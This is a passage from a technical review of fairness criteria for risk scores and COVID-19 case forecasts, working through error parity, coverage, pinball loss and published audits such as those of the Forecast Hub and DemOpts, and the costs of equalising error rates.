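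Supporters of equal error rates can still rely on false negative rates if the model flags unrecorded cases about as often as recorded ones. In the outreach example, their complaint that the model misses a larger share of cases in group B holds even without that assumption, because group B's false negative rate is at least 33% in every column of the first table, against 10% in group A. Supporters should be much more cautious about false positive rates, which ranged from 0% to 11.4%.

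Calibration and predictive parity are harder to defend when the records are in doubt. An audit can show only that a score is calibrated to the records, so auditors should report how many unrecorded cases would reverse the result, as Fogliato and colleagues do. Doubts about the records do not justify statistical parity either, because they do not by themselves show that the groups have equal needs.

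People who judge decisions by their results need to know the true risks, though perhaps not exactly. According to the files, 500 calls find 300 cases however the department divides the calls among people who score 0.6. If the missing cases are spread evenly, calling group B's high scorers first finds 360 cases, compared with about 338 under a lottery. If the missing cases are all people who score 0.1, the order makes no difference. Calling group B first is therefore at least as good in every scenario, and the department can do it before anyone establishes which scenario is correct.

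Choosing the right outcome also matters. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) favour judging medical algorithms by their consequences, but report a concern about models that predict how many years of life a patient would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model could rate screening as less valuable for them even when their risk of cancer is the same.

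Better data could resolve much of this uncertainty. Antibody surveys test blood for signs of past infection, so they can find people who were never tested while they were ill. Smolyak and colleagues cite one that estimated infections in 2020 at 3 to 10 times the reported number, depending on the period. Judging fairness requires knowing whether that multiple differs between groups or counties, so a national figure is not enough. These surveys are also too slow to track a fast-moving epidemic.

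Excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected from earlier years, do not depend on testing or on the cause a doctor recorded. Smolyak and colleagues cite research in which excess deaths caused indirectly by the pandemic and missing from official COVID-19 counts were three to four times as common among Black people. But excess deaths reflect the combined effects of infection, quality of care and disrupted services, and in a small county they are hard to distinguish from chance variation.

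For the outreach programme, an audit of the records would be more direct. The department could pick people in group B at random and examine them whether or not they had seen a doctor. Among 100 people who score 0.6, it would find about 90 cases if the missing cases are spread evenly, and about 60 if the missing cases all score 0.1. It would need a larger sample of low scorers, perhaps 400, to tell a true risk of 15% from the recorded 10%. It should examine group A in the same way, since it has only assumed that those records are complete.

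## Measuring fairness in forecasts of case counts

So far the outcomes have been binary, such as whether a person falls ill or whether a district has a surge. Most epidemic forecasts predict a number, such as how many cases a county will report next week. A forecast of 400 cases is rarely exactly right, and we can class it as a true or false positive only after choosing a threshold. The fairness criteria therefore need new versions, based on how far a forecast misses and how much uncertainty the forecaster reports. We assume at first that every case is recorded.

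### Error parity and coverage

The counterpart of equal error rates is **error parity**, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, proposed as a criterion for numerical predictions. It requires forecast errors to have the same distribution in each group:

P(error ≤ e | A) = P(error ≤ e | B) for every size of error e

Forecasts can have the same average error for two groups and still be unfair to one of them. Suppose forecasts are always exactly right for group A's counties, but for group B's counties they are 50% too high in half the weeks and 50% too low in the other half. The average error is zero for both groups, but only group B's hospitals keep running out of beds when the forecasts are too low.

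The counterpart of calibration is **coverage**. A careful forecaster gives a range as well as a single number, and a 95% interval should contain the actual count 95% of the time in each group:

P(lower end ≤ Y ≤ upper end | A) = P(lower end ≤ Y ≤ upper end | B) = 95%

Suppose a county's 95% interval runs from 80 to 120 cases, but the real uncertainty is twice as large as the forecaster thinks. The interval will then contain the count only about 67% of the time. Officials who prepare for 120 cases will believe the chance of more cases than that is one in 40, when it is closer to one in six. If this happened only in counties with many Hispanic residents, officials would have to read the same interval differently depending on who lived there. This is the usual complaint about miscalibrated scores.

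As with calibration, a forecaster can easily achieve the right coverage with useless forecasts. A forecaster could get 95% coverage by publishing an interval from zero to the county's entire population in 19 weeks out of 20, and one that cannot contain the actual count in the twentieth. The width of the intervals therefore matters too.

### Pinball loss

Pinball loss takes both into account. It applies to forecasts that come as quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is the number that the forecaster thinks the count has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If q is the forecast for quantile τ and y is the actual count, then

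loss = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

Suppose a forecaster gives 500 cases as the 90% quantile. The loss is 0.9 × 100 = 90 if 600 cases occur and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if 400 occur. The count of 600 is a much worse sign because the forecast gave only a one in ten chance of more than 500 cases.

These weights give forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Raising q by one case adds 0.1 to the loss if the count is lower than q and subtracts 0.9 if it is higher. If the count has a 90% chance of being lower, the expected increase (0.9 × 0.1) equals the expected decrease (0.1 × 0.9), so the forecaster gains nothing by raising q. At the median the two weights are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error. Averaging the loss over several quantiles gives one number per forecast, which is low only when the quantiles are close together and near the observed count.

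### A perfect forecaster and two counties

Suppose two counties have 100,000 people each, and the first averages 400 cases a week while the second averages 100. The weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when many people each have a small, independent chance of one. Its standard deviation is the square root of its average, so the counts typically vary by 20 cases in the first county and 10 in the second. The forecaster knows both averages and the distribution, so no one could forecast the counts more accurately.

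| | 400-case county | 100-case county |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 20 | 10 |
| 95% interval | About 361 to 439 | About 80 to 120 |
| Coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Average absolute error, in cases | 16 | 8 |
| Average error relative to expected cases | 4% | 8% |

Coverage is right in both counties, but error parity fails. The 400-case county has twice the absolute error and half the relative error, so an auditor can make either county look worse served by choosing which error to report. Dividing the absolute errors by population doesn't change the comparison, because the populations are equal. As with Hedden's coins, the predictor is perfect and the errors differ because some outcomes vary more than others. Differences in expected counts make the errors unequal here, as differences in base rates did for yes-or-no outcomes.

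The forecaster cannot reduce the errors in either county. To equalise the absolute errors, they would have to make the forecast for the 100-case county worse, for instance by publishing 115 or 116 as the central estimate. To equalise the relative errors, they would have to publish about 431 for the 400-case county.

In this example, the square root gives a neutral scale, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average. Counting 420 cases instead of 400 changes the square root by 0.49, and so does counting 110 instead of 100. An auditor who compared the square roots of forecasts and counts would find almost no difference in error between the counties.

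This works only if all the error comes from chance, but forecasters are also unsure how fast an epidemic is growing. If growth could leave each county 20% above or below its forecast, the absolute errors would be about 80 cases in the larger county and 20 in the smaller. The relative errors would be equal, so relative error would be the neutral scale. In the county forecasts that Gursoy and Kakadiaris examined, the average miss was between 26% and 41%, depending on the model. Chance alone would produce an average miss of only 4% or 8% in counties the size of the two in this example, so uncertainty about growth and reporting probably causes most of the error. But in a county expecting four cases, chance alone produces an average miss of 39%, so no single scale is neutral for both large and small counts.

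### The Google-Harvard model

Google and Harvard researchers checked their own COVID-19 model for unequal errors. Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021) describe the model in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*. A standard epidemic model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed, and sets the rates at which they move between these groups. The researchers trained their model to estimate these rates from data on mobility, age, weather and many other factors. It forecast deaths, cases and hospital use four weeks ahead, with forecasts for more than 3,000 US counties.

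Tsai and colleagues kept race and gender out of the model's inputs but used them to check its results. They divided counties into quarters by age, gender, median income, race and population density, compared the average percentage error in each quarter, and found no major concerns. Arık and colleagues report in more detail that errors had statistically significant relationships with several demographic variables, but that for most subgroups only small correlations remained after adjustment for other factors. They attribute the differences in error between places to case counts, not systematic bias. The two-county example shows how case counts can produce such differences even when the forecasts are perfect.

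Tsai and colleagues advise auditors to normalise errors before comparing groups. A model that forecasts cases among white and Indigenous Americans will have a larger absolute error for white Americans simply because there are more of them. Normalised errors might show that the model is less accurate for Indigenous Americans. Likewise, a community with more infections should not count as unfairly treated merely because larger case counts produce larger errors.

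This advice helps avoid one mistake but can lead to the opposite one. Relative error makes the 100-case county look worse served, even though the forecaster has done nothing wrong there either.

The choice of denominator also matters. Tsai and colleagues divided errors by the cumulative deaths in each state or county, which makes the errors look small because the total includes deaths from before the forecast. In the evaluation by Arık and colleagues, the average error in state case forecasts was 37.8% of new cases over the four weeks, but only 9.2% of all cases so far.

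Dividing errors by cumulative deaths can also make forecasts look more accurate for some groups. Suppose a forecast misses this month's deaths by 10 in each of two counties, one with 400 deaths so far and the other with 100. The errors are 2.5% and 10%. Forecasts will therefore seem more accurate later in the pandemic for communities that had many deaths early on. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous communities had much higher rates of COVID-19 than others, so this could have hidden a real disparity in accuracy. Dividing by new deaths would avoid the problem but give extreme percentages in counties with one or two new deaths.

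Tsai and colleagues also recommend repeating the check for different dates and forecast lengths. When older Americans got vaccines first, for example, their death rates fell faster than those of younger people, and a model that had been accurate for both age groups might no longer be. They warn that compartmental models treat everyone within a compartment as behaving alike. Service and factory workers had to keep going in while others stayed at home, so a model that leaves out this difference can give a wrong forecast of how the disease will spread where many of these workers live.

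Google's *COVID-19 Public Forecasts*, a 2021 case study of the review, lists the groups the team chose to compare, including African American, Hispanic and white populations, prisoners, meat-processing workers, undocumented immigrants and nursing home residents. The team assumed that counties where a group makes up a large share of the population are good proxies for the group as a whole. This assumption is doubtful for prisoners, who may live in a rural county but have little contact with its other residents.

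An early fairness analysis, quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and Harvard release COVID-19 prediction models*, reported that the Google and Harvard forecasts had lower absolute and relative errors than a comparison model's in predominantly African American, Hispanic and white counties. This does not establish error parity, because a model can be more accurate than another for every group and still be much less accurate for one group than for the others. The comparison is still useful to officials choosing between the two models, since the better one would improve forecasts for all three groups.

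Arık and colleagues call their model's uncertainty estimates well calibrated. They found, for instance, that forecasts tended to be less accurate when their five best models disagreed more. This property is useful but weaker than coverage, which requires the stated intervals to contain the right share of counts. They also suggest withholding the most uncertain forecasts. In Japan, keeping only the most confident half would have cut the average percentage error for deaths by a quarter. An audit of the remaining forecasts would miss any place whose forecasts were all withheld.

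### Comparing whole distributions

Gursoy and Kakadiaris wanted a test that would catch any difference in error between groups, not just a difference in the average. The auditor first chooses how to measure error, for example as a number of cases or as a percentage of the actual count, and whether to distinguish overestimates from underestimates. They recommend repeating the analysis with each plausible measure and reporting all the results.

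The auditor then applies the Anderson-Darling test, which estimates how likely differences as large as those observed would be if every group's errors came from the same distribution. If the difference is significant, the auditor looks for its source by separately comparing the mean, variance, skewness (whether one tail is longer) and kurtosis (how many extreme errors there are) of each group's errors. For each of these measures, a computer shuffles the group labels many thousands of times and records how much the groups differ after each shuffle. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

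They tried the method on 2021 forecasts of weekly cases from four teams and from an ensemble, a forecast that combines many models. They labelled a county White if its share of non-Hispanic white residents was above the national share of just under 60%, and Non-White otherwise. This gave 2,494 White and 648 Non-White counties. They measured errors as percentages of the actual count, with negative numbers for forecasts that were too low.

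| Forecast | Average error, White counties | Average error, Non-White counties | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | 6% | 59% | 112% |
| University of Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55% | 66% |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% |

All five failed the test. Forecasts for White counties were lower relative to the actual counts, and forecasts for Non-White counties were less consistent, though the difference in consistency was not statistically significant for the University of Virginia. It is hard to say which group was worse off. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that forecasts that are too low could bring a county fewer medical resources, but also looser restrictions.

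The finding about White counties is weaker than it looks. Gursoy and Kakadiaris dropped every week in which a county had fewer than 100 new cases, because small counts and revised records gave erratic percentages. This cut the data from more than 150,000 forecasts per model to as few as 44,000. It also selected weeks by their outcome. If a county's expected count is exactly 100 cases a week, about half its weeks fall below 100 and are dropped. The remaining weeks average about 108 cases, so a perfect forecast of 100 looks about 7% too low.

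This effect is strongest in counties that report about 100 cases and negligible in large cities. White counties made up 79% of all counties but 76% of the remaining data, which suggests that they fell below the cutoff somewhat more often. The cutoff could therefore explain part of the difference in average errors. The researchers noticed that another part comes from forecasts of zero cases in White counties that later reported at least 100. Those forecasts look more like the result of faulty inputs than of misjudging the epidemic. An auditor could avoid the selection problem by excluding counties with low forecasts or small populations instead of those with low reported case counts.

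A failed test also does not show that a difference is large. With tens of thousands of forecasts, the test can detect trivial differences, and it treats each county and week as independent evidence, although neighbouring counties and successive weeks resemble each other. The ensemble's standard deviations of 33% and 36% are not alarming. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge that some of the significant differences may not matter in practice and present the case study as a reason for further research.

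### The audit of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In a much larger study, Abrar and colleagues audited the Hub's weekly case forecasts for 3,067 counties between July 2020 and October 2022. Thirty-six teams made the forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and each forecast gave seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, used the Hub's forecasts in its official communications.

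For each forecast, the researchers averaged the pinball loss over the seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population. They discarded the largest 1% of these losses, since a few extreme values can distort a regression, and took the square root of the rest. Their printed formula has the wrong sign for counts above the forecast, which would make those losses negative. This is presumably a misprint, because negative losses would have no real square roots.

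Many counties did not record cases by race, so forecasts for Hispanic and white residents could not be compared directly. Instead, a regression estimated how the error varied with the Hispanic, Black and Asian shares of a county's population. It adjusted for the share of residents over 65, some common illnesses, the state, the phase of the pandemic, how far ahead the forecast was made, the type of model and whether the model used data on people's movements. In the main regression, the error was multiplied by 1.216 for the Hispanic share, 0.976 for the Black share and 0.515 for the Asian share, with the white share as the reference. A separate regression found that errors were 6.5% higher in the least urban counties than in large metropolitan areas, and 2.7% higher in small and medium metropolitan areas.

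Abrar and colleagues conclude that errors were 21.6% higher for Hispanic populations, 2.4% lower for Black populations and 48.5% lower for Asian populations. They suspect that Hispanic and rural counties have poorer data, less access to testing or more complicated patterns of spread. The audit is valuable because it covers many models over a long period, but its figures need some interpretation.

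### What the coefficients mean

The coefficients make sense only as the effect of changing a group's whole share of the population, from a county where everyone is white to one where everyone is Hispanic, Black or Asian. Abrar and colleagues describe each coefficient as the effect of a 1% increase in the group's share, which cannot be right. If each extra percentage point of Hispanic residents multiplied the error by 1.216, a county that was half Hispanic would have more than 17,000 times the error of a county with no Hispanic residents. A county that was 10% Asian would have 99.9% less error than one with no Asian residents.

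If the square root of the loss is 1.216 times as high, the loss is about 1.216², or 1.48, times as high. The table gives the approximate effect on the loss, first for the whole change and then for a county where the group's share is 10 percentage points higher and the white share 10 points lower.

| Group | Reported coefficient | Effect on the loss, whole population | Effect on the loss, 10 points |
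|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.216 | 48% higher | 4% higher |
| Black | 0.976 | 5% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Asian | 0.515 | 73% lower | 12% lower |

The reported 21.6% understates the contrast between an all-Hispanic and an all-white county but greatly overstates the effect of a one-percentage-point difference in the Hispanic share. The figures for the whole Asian population do not correspond to any real county, since no American county has an Asian majority and the average Asian share is 1.5%. By the same conversion, the loss is about 13% higher in the least urban counties.

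In the main regression by Abrar and colleagues, one of the three minority groups had higher errors, although their summary says that minority groups often do. They left out American Indians and Alaska Natives because four fifths of counties have hardly any such residents. The audit therefore cannot show how well the forecasts served this group, whose COVID-19 deaths were missing most often from death certificates.

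The margins of error around these estimates are also misleadingly small. The regression treats about 1.5 million observations as independent, but many of them concern the same county in the same week, when an unexpected outbreak would make nearly every team's forecast wrong at once. The Black coefficient is so close to 1 that a more realistic margin of error might well include no difference.

### Large errors or large outbreaks?

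The audit divides by population, which makes the 400-case county appear worse served than the 100-case county. A perfect forecaster would have twice the pinball loss in the 400-case county, and the square root of that loss would be about 1.4 times as large. The audit would therefore report a 41% disparity between two counties with perfect forecasts.

The same thing could have happened nationally if heavily Hispanic counties had more cases per resident. Suppose forecast errors are proportional to the number of cases, as they are when most of the uncertainty is about growth. Case rates 48% higher in an all-Hispanic county than in an all-white one would then produce the whole Hispanic coefficient, even if the forecasts were equally accurate in relative terms. The regression adjusts for state and pandemic phase, which captures some of the variation in case rates, but it doesn't adjust for each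 county's case rate.

The results for different phases fit this explanation. *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) divides the period into seven phases at the peaks and troughs of national cases. The figures compare the square root of the loss with that for white populations, again for the whole share.

| Phase | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
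|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +102% | +113% | −86% |
| 1 | +37% | −7% | −71% |
| 2 | +11% | −16% | +20% |
| 3 | +16% | +15% | −89% |
| 4 | −8% | −43% | −14% |
| 5 | 0% | −20% | +387% |
| 6 | +12% | +13% | −55% |

Forecast errors were higher for minority communities in ten of the 21 comparisons and lower in the other eleven, one of them by a negligible amount. Such large swings are easier to explain if errors rose as successive waves of the virus hit different parts of the country than if forecasters were persistently worse at predicting cases in particular communities. Data problems could also have changed over time, and Abrar and colleagues suggest that shortages of tests and past data explain the large early gaps.

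The baseline models, simple forecasts used as a yardstick for more ambitious ones, are more informative. The Hispanic disparity was 28% for the baselines and 18% for the ensembles. Cases in Hispanic counties seem to have been more numerous, or harder to predict with a simple rule. The ensembles improved on the baselines more in Hispanic counties than in white ones, which seems to have reduced the disparity. An auditor could make this comparison from the start by dividing each model's error by the baseline's error for the same county and week. That would measure what the forecaster contributed, but it would hide any problem in the case data that affected both models.

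Error per resident is still a useful measure when a state is preparing hospital beds, because an unexpected patient needs a bed whether the county's forecast was 400 cases or 100. People in the 400-case county face more unexpected cases per resident, and the state may want to hold more beds in reserve for them. They have a claim to those beds because of the outbreak, not because the forecaster neglected them.

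### Small counties

Chance could also explain much of the gap between rural and urban counties. Suppose a rural county has 10,000 people and an expected count of 40 cases, the same rate as in the 400-case county. A forecast that gets the expected count exactly right will still miss by about 5 cases on average, or 50 per 100,000 residents, compared with 16 per 100,000 in the larger county. The audit did not adjust for population size.

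Chance should matter most in short-range forecasts, because uncertainty about growth accumulates over longer horizons and eventually outweighs it. The audit's results fit this pattern. Errors in the least urban counties were 13.3% higher than in large metropolitan areas for forecasts one week ahead, but only 2.0% higher for forecasts four weeks ahead. Abrar and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the shrinking gaps, with bias in the case data in place of chance, and both explanations could be true.

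Some of the rural disadvantage may arise because fewer modelling teams cover small counties. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* (White, McCorvie and colleagues, 2023) found that the combined forecast was worse in less populous counties, partly for this reason. A very simple model from the state health department ranked fourth overall but was the best in twelve counties. Public health agencies could ask more teams to cover small counties, or use whichever model has worked best in each. This would improve forecasts for those counties without making forecasts for other counties worse.

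White and colleagues also divided errors by each county's normal hospital capacity, so a miss of 10 patients counts as 5% in a county with 200 beds and 40% in a county with 25. This scale makes sense if the worry is that local hospitals will fill up, but less so if neighbouring counties share beds. Allocation scoring counts the need a forecast would have left unmet, which avoids the choice of scale, but it applies to only one use of the forecast at a time.

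### Choosing a model by its disparities

Abrar and colleagues also found that deep learning models and ensembles had the most balanced errors overall. Models that used data on people's movements, mostly from mobile phones, had a Hispanic disparity of 19%, compared with 31% for models that did not. The researchers suggest that this data helps reduce disparities. But teams that used it differed from other teams in many ways, so the best test would be to run the same model with and without it.

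Abrar and colleagues built a dashboard with a "fairness nutritional card" for each model. The card reports the Accuracy Equality Ratio that Smolyak and colleagues used. Here, the ratio compares errors in counties where Hispanic residents are the largest group with errors in counties where white residents are. One model from Iowa State University had a median ratio of 1.59, with values from 1.17 to 4.77 depending on the phase and forecast length. The ratio for another model, LUcompUncertLab-VAR_3streams, stayed between 1.23 and 1.33, and Abrar and colleagues suggest that this model might be the better choice.

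The ratio alone is not enough to decide that. Suppose one model has a loss of 10 in white counties and 15 in Hispanic ones, and another has losses of 20 and 24. The second model has the lower ratio, 1.2 instead of 1.5, although it is worse for both groups. The card would be more useful if it showed each group's error next to the ratio. The same caution applies to methods that train models towards error parity, such as the one in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization* (Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues, 2026).

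All these comparisons concern counties, not people. A county with many Hispanic residents might have large forecast errors because of an outbreak at a factory where most workers are white. This hardly matters for decisions about whole counties, since everyone in a county gets the same forecast and shares the same hospitals. But it matters a great deal when officials make decisions about Hispanic residents, such as where to hold Spanish-language vaccination clinics. Measuring how accurate the forecasts were for these residents would require case records that include ethnicity.

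### Checking coverage by group

Coverage avoids the problem of scale. A count of 450 is outside an interval of 361 to 439 whether we express both as cases, cases per resident or a percentage of the forecast. The perfect forecaster passes in both counties, and an overconfident one fails wherever the intervals are too narrow. This is a strong reason to start with coverage for anyone who wants one criterion for every county.

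It would also be easy to calculate from the Hub's seven quantiles, which define 95%, 80% and 50% intervals around the median. An auditor could count how often each interval contained the reported number of cases in counties with large and small Hispanic shares, in rural and urban counties, and in each phase. Counting misses above and below the interval separately would be useful, because an unexpected surge usually does more harm than an unexpected lull.

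The auditor would need many weeks of data. When a new variant arrives, case counts in most counties can exceed their forecast intervals in the same week, so forecasts for 3,000 counties in one week provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent forecasts. A group's intervals might also be too narrow during one wave and too wide during the next, and its average coverage would then look good.

The auditor should also report the width of the intervals. If intervals in rural counties contain the right share of counts but are three times as wide relative to expected cases as those elsewhere, they represent the uncertainty accurately but give rural officials less to plan with. In a county expecting 40 cases, even a perfect forecaster's 95% interval runs from about 28 to 52, and only a larger population would narrow it relative to expected cases. If the county's interval runs from 5 to 150, better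 data or another modelling team might narrow it.

Abrar and colleagues urge the CDC and the teams that supply its forecasts to publish fairness measures alongside accuracy. Good measures would be interval coverage, interval width and error relative to the baseline, each reported by group of counties. Intervals that contain reported case counts as often as they should can still miss the true number of infections where tests are scarce.

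## What it costs to equalise errors

When an audit shows that a model's error rates differ between groups, its developers can look for better data, but many published methods work with the data they already have. These methods change how the model learns, the scores it produces, or the decisions based on those scores. They often narrow the gap, but they usually leave someone worse off.

### Adjusting the decisions

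Hardt and colleagues showed how to equalise error rates without retraining the model. Their method, called post-processing, needs each person's score and group, plus aggregate figures on how often the outcome occurs at each score in each group.

The department's options for group A can be plotted on a graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of cases found on the vertical axis. A threshold of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 40% and finds 90% of cases. Calling nobody gives 0% on both axes, and calling everybody gives 100% on both. The department can reach any point on a line between two of these points by choosing some of the people it calls at random. For example, calling only a random half of the people in group A who score 0.6 gives 20% and 45%. The points on and below these lines form the region the department can reach for group A, and group B has its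 own region. The two groups can have equal error rates only where the regions overlap, and the best choices lie on the upper edge of the overlap.

Let x be the false positive rate and z the share of cases found. The two edges that matter are

z = 2.25x (group A, calling some high scorers)

z = 0.6 + 4/9 × (x − 0.1) (group B, calling all high scorers and some low scorers)

They cross at x = 4/13 and z = 9/13. To reach this point, the department calls 10/13 of the people in group A who score 0.6, everyone in group B who scores 0.6, and 3/13 of the people in group B who score 0.1. Both groups then have false positive and false negative rates of 30.8%.

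The table compares this with the department's original rule and with the best way to equalise false negative rates alone. Net benefit again gives a false alarm half the weight of a found case and subtracts it.

| | One threshold | Equal false negative rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 800 | 600 | 846 |
| Cases found | 480 | 360 | 415 |
| False alarms | 320 | 240 | 431 |
| False negative rate, A and B | 10% and 40% | 40% and 40% | 30.8% and 30.8% |
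| False positive rate, A and B | 40% and 10% | 27% and 10% | 30.8% and 30.8% |
| Positive predictive value, A and B | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% | 60% and 36% |
| Net benefit | 320 | 240 | 200 |

Equalising both error rates leads to 18 more cases being found in group B and 83 fewer in group A. A random draw takes calls away from some people in group A with a 60% risk and gives calls to some people in group B with a 10% risk.

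As the middle column shows, the least harmful way to equalise false negative rates is to stop calling 200 people in group A who score 0.6, while group B gets exactly the same calls as before. This is because calls to low scorers do more harm than good at the department's weights. If a false alarm did less than about 0.29 times as much harm as a found case does good, it would do less harm overall to call 600 low scorers in group B instead, bringing its false negative rate down to 10%. Equalising false negative rates can therefore mean finding more cases in one group or fewer in the other, depending on how much harm false alarms do.

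Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible one, post-processing it gives the best decisions that meet the criterion, and that a nearly optimal score gives nearly optimal decisions. They warn that the result may still be poor in absolute terms, and recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

### Withholding information

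Post-processing breaks predictive parity in the last column of the table. Pleiss and colleagues wanted to keep the scores calibrated while equalising one kind of error cost, such as the average amount by which cases' scores fall short of 1. Their algorithm replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-served group with that group's base rate. The share of people who lose their own score is

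α = (cost to match − current cost) / (cost with no information − current cost)

Suppose better data had already lowered group B's false negative cost from 0.60 to 0.50. Group A's cost is 0.45, and it would rise by 0.15 to 0.60 if everyone in the group scored 0.40. Matching group B requires a rise of only 0.05, so α = 0.05/0.15, or one third. The department would give a score of 0.40 to a randomly chosen third of group A. The scores would remain calibrated, because 40% of a random sample of group A falls ill.

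With the department's actual data, α is 0.15/0.15 = 1, so everyone in group A gets 0.40. At a threshold of one half, the department calls nobody in group A, and the group's net benefit drops from 240 to zero. At a threshold of one third, it calls all 1,000 people, and the net benefit is 100. Group B gains nothing at either threshold. Equalising the false positive cost instead would require α = 3, which is impossible.

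Pleiss and colleagues tried the algorithm on three datasets:

- **Income.** The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Equalising the false negative cost between women and men worked, but it widened the gap in false positive cost and increased total error.
- **Heart disease.** The data covered 906 adults, and false negatives counted three times as much as false positives. The combined costs for middle-aged and older people were already close, so the adjustment cost little.
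- **COMPAS.** Matching the false positive cost for black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everyone the base rate, so no solution existed.

"On Fairness and Calibration" raises two objections to its own method. The method equalises errors between groups only by making the model worse for one group, and it chooses at random which members of that group get the worse predictions. A different algorithm might spread the extra errors more evenly, but the paper proves that none could meet the same requirements with fewer errors. For COMPAS, it concludes that the most meaningful change would be better data or features for black defendants.

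### Penalising a forecast model during training

Awasthi and colleagues instead changed how a COVID-19 forecasting model learns. Such a model adjusts itself, batch by batch, to reduce a measure of error, in this case pinball loss. Their method, DemOpts (short for Demographic Optimization), adds a penalty when errors are associated with the racial or ethnic make-up of counties. It repeats three steps during training:

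1. It calculates the pinball loss for each forecast, averaged over seven quantiles.
2. It fits a regression that estimates how the loss varies with the Asian, Black, Hispanic and white shares of a county's population, and with how far ahead the forecast looks.
3. For each group whose share has a statistically significant coefficient, it increases the loss:

adjusted loss = loss × (1 + the sum of |coefficient| × group's share)

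If the Hispanic share were the only significant variable, with a coefficient of 0.4, the method would add 20% to the loss in a county where half the residents are Hispanic.

The formula ignores the coefficient's sign, so the loss also rises where a group already has smaller errors. A larger loss normally leads training to fit those counties more closely, which would widen the gap. The penalty can push towards parity only if training also accounts for how the forecasts change the coefficients.

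The data ran from March to November 2020, with 207 days for training and 49 for testing. The model used past cases, movements of mobile phone users between counties, and demographic data to forecast cases up to 50 days ahead. Awasthi and colleagues labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group, which gave 2,825 white, 127 Black, 126 Hispanic and 6 Asian counties. They compared DemOpts with both an uncorrected version of the same model and three existing methods.

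An earlier version of the paper, *DemOpts* (2024), reports different losses for the corrected model. The table gives both sets, per 1,000 residents.

| Counties | No correction | DemOpts, 2024 version | DemOpts, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.482 | 2.938 | 1.741 |
| Black | 0.600 | 1.611 | 1.015 |
| Hispanic | 2.784 | 3.709 | 3.597 |
| White | 2.546 | 3.906 | 3.192 |

Forecasts got worse for every group in both versions. In the 2026 figures, the loss rose by 25% in white counties, 29% in Hispanic counties and 69% in Black counties, and it more than tripled in Asian counties. Asian and Black counties had started with the smallest errors, so their larger proportional increases moved their ratios to white counties closer to 1. Hispanic counties were the only minority group that started with larger errors than white counties, and that gap grew from 9% to 13%.

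Even the gap between Black and white counties narrowed by only one measure. The ratio of their errors moved closer to 1, from 0.24 to 0.32, but the absolute difference grew from 1.95 to 2.18. The original gaps may not have been unfair, since errors per resident tend to be smaller where fewer people catch the virus.

The paper's significance tests do not match its average losses. The first column below comes from the 2026 table of tests, and the second is the difference between the 2026 averages.

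| Difference in loss under DemOpts | In the table of tests | From the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Asian minus Black | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| Asian minus Hispanic | −0.77 | −1.86 |
| Asian minus white | −0.96 | −1.45 |
| Black minus Hispanic | −2.09 | −2.58 |
| Black minus white | −2.29 | −2.18 |
| Hispanic minus white | −0.19 | 0.41 |

The first column matches the averages in the 2024 version, so Awasthi and colleagues seem to have updated one table but not the other. They rely on these tests to claim that DemOpts removed the significant differences between Asian counties and white or Hispanic ones, but the actual difference between Asian and Hispanic counties is more than twice the one in the table of tests. Even with the right averages, a non-significant result would be weak evidence of equality, because there are only six Asian counties. They also report that DemOpts came closer to parity than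 the next best method by 69.4% for Asian counties and 23% for Black counties. Those percentages also follow from the 2024 results, and the 2026 results give 44% and 11%.

The 2024 *DemOpts* paper describes the added error as small, at 1 to 2.5 cases per 1,000 people, and acceptable if parity requires it. But the increase is large relative to the uncorrected loss, which was only about 2.5 in white counties and well below 1 in Asian and Black counties. A health department that used the corrected forecasts would plan less well in all four kinds of county, with no benefit to any resident.

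### Courts, hospitals and lenders

The best-known early estimate of the losses from imposing fairness criteria comes from criminal justice. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County to train their own model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. For each fairness criterion, they then looked for the rule that would meet it and prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. The table compares these rules with a single risk threshold for all defendants, using averages over 100 random splits of the data.

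| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Among 1,000 defendants, equalising false positive rates would mean detaining 42 people whom a single threshold would release, and releasing 42 higher-risk people whom it would detain. However, the single threshold would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for violence, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

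These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They depend on arrest records, and the researchers selected defendants using the kind of rule that Barenstein later found to be flawed. The figures also depend on holding the detention rate fixed. A court could instead equalise false positive rates by releasing more black defendants without detaining anyone new. Violent crime would then rise further, but fewer people would be detained, a benefit the estimates do not include.

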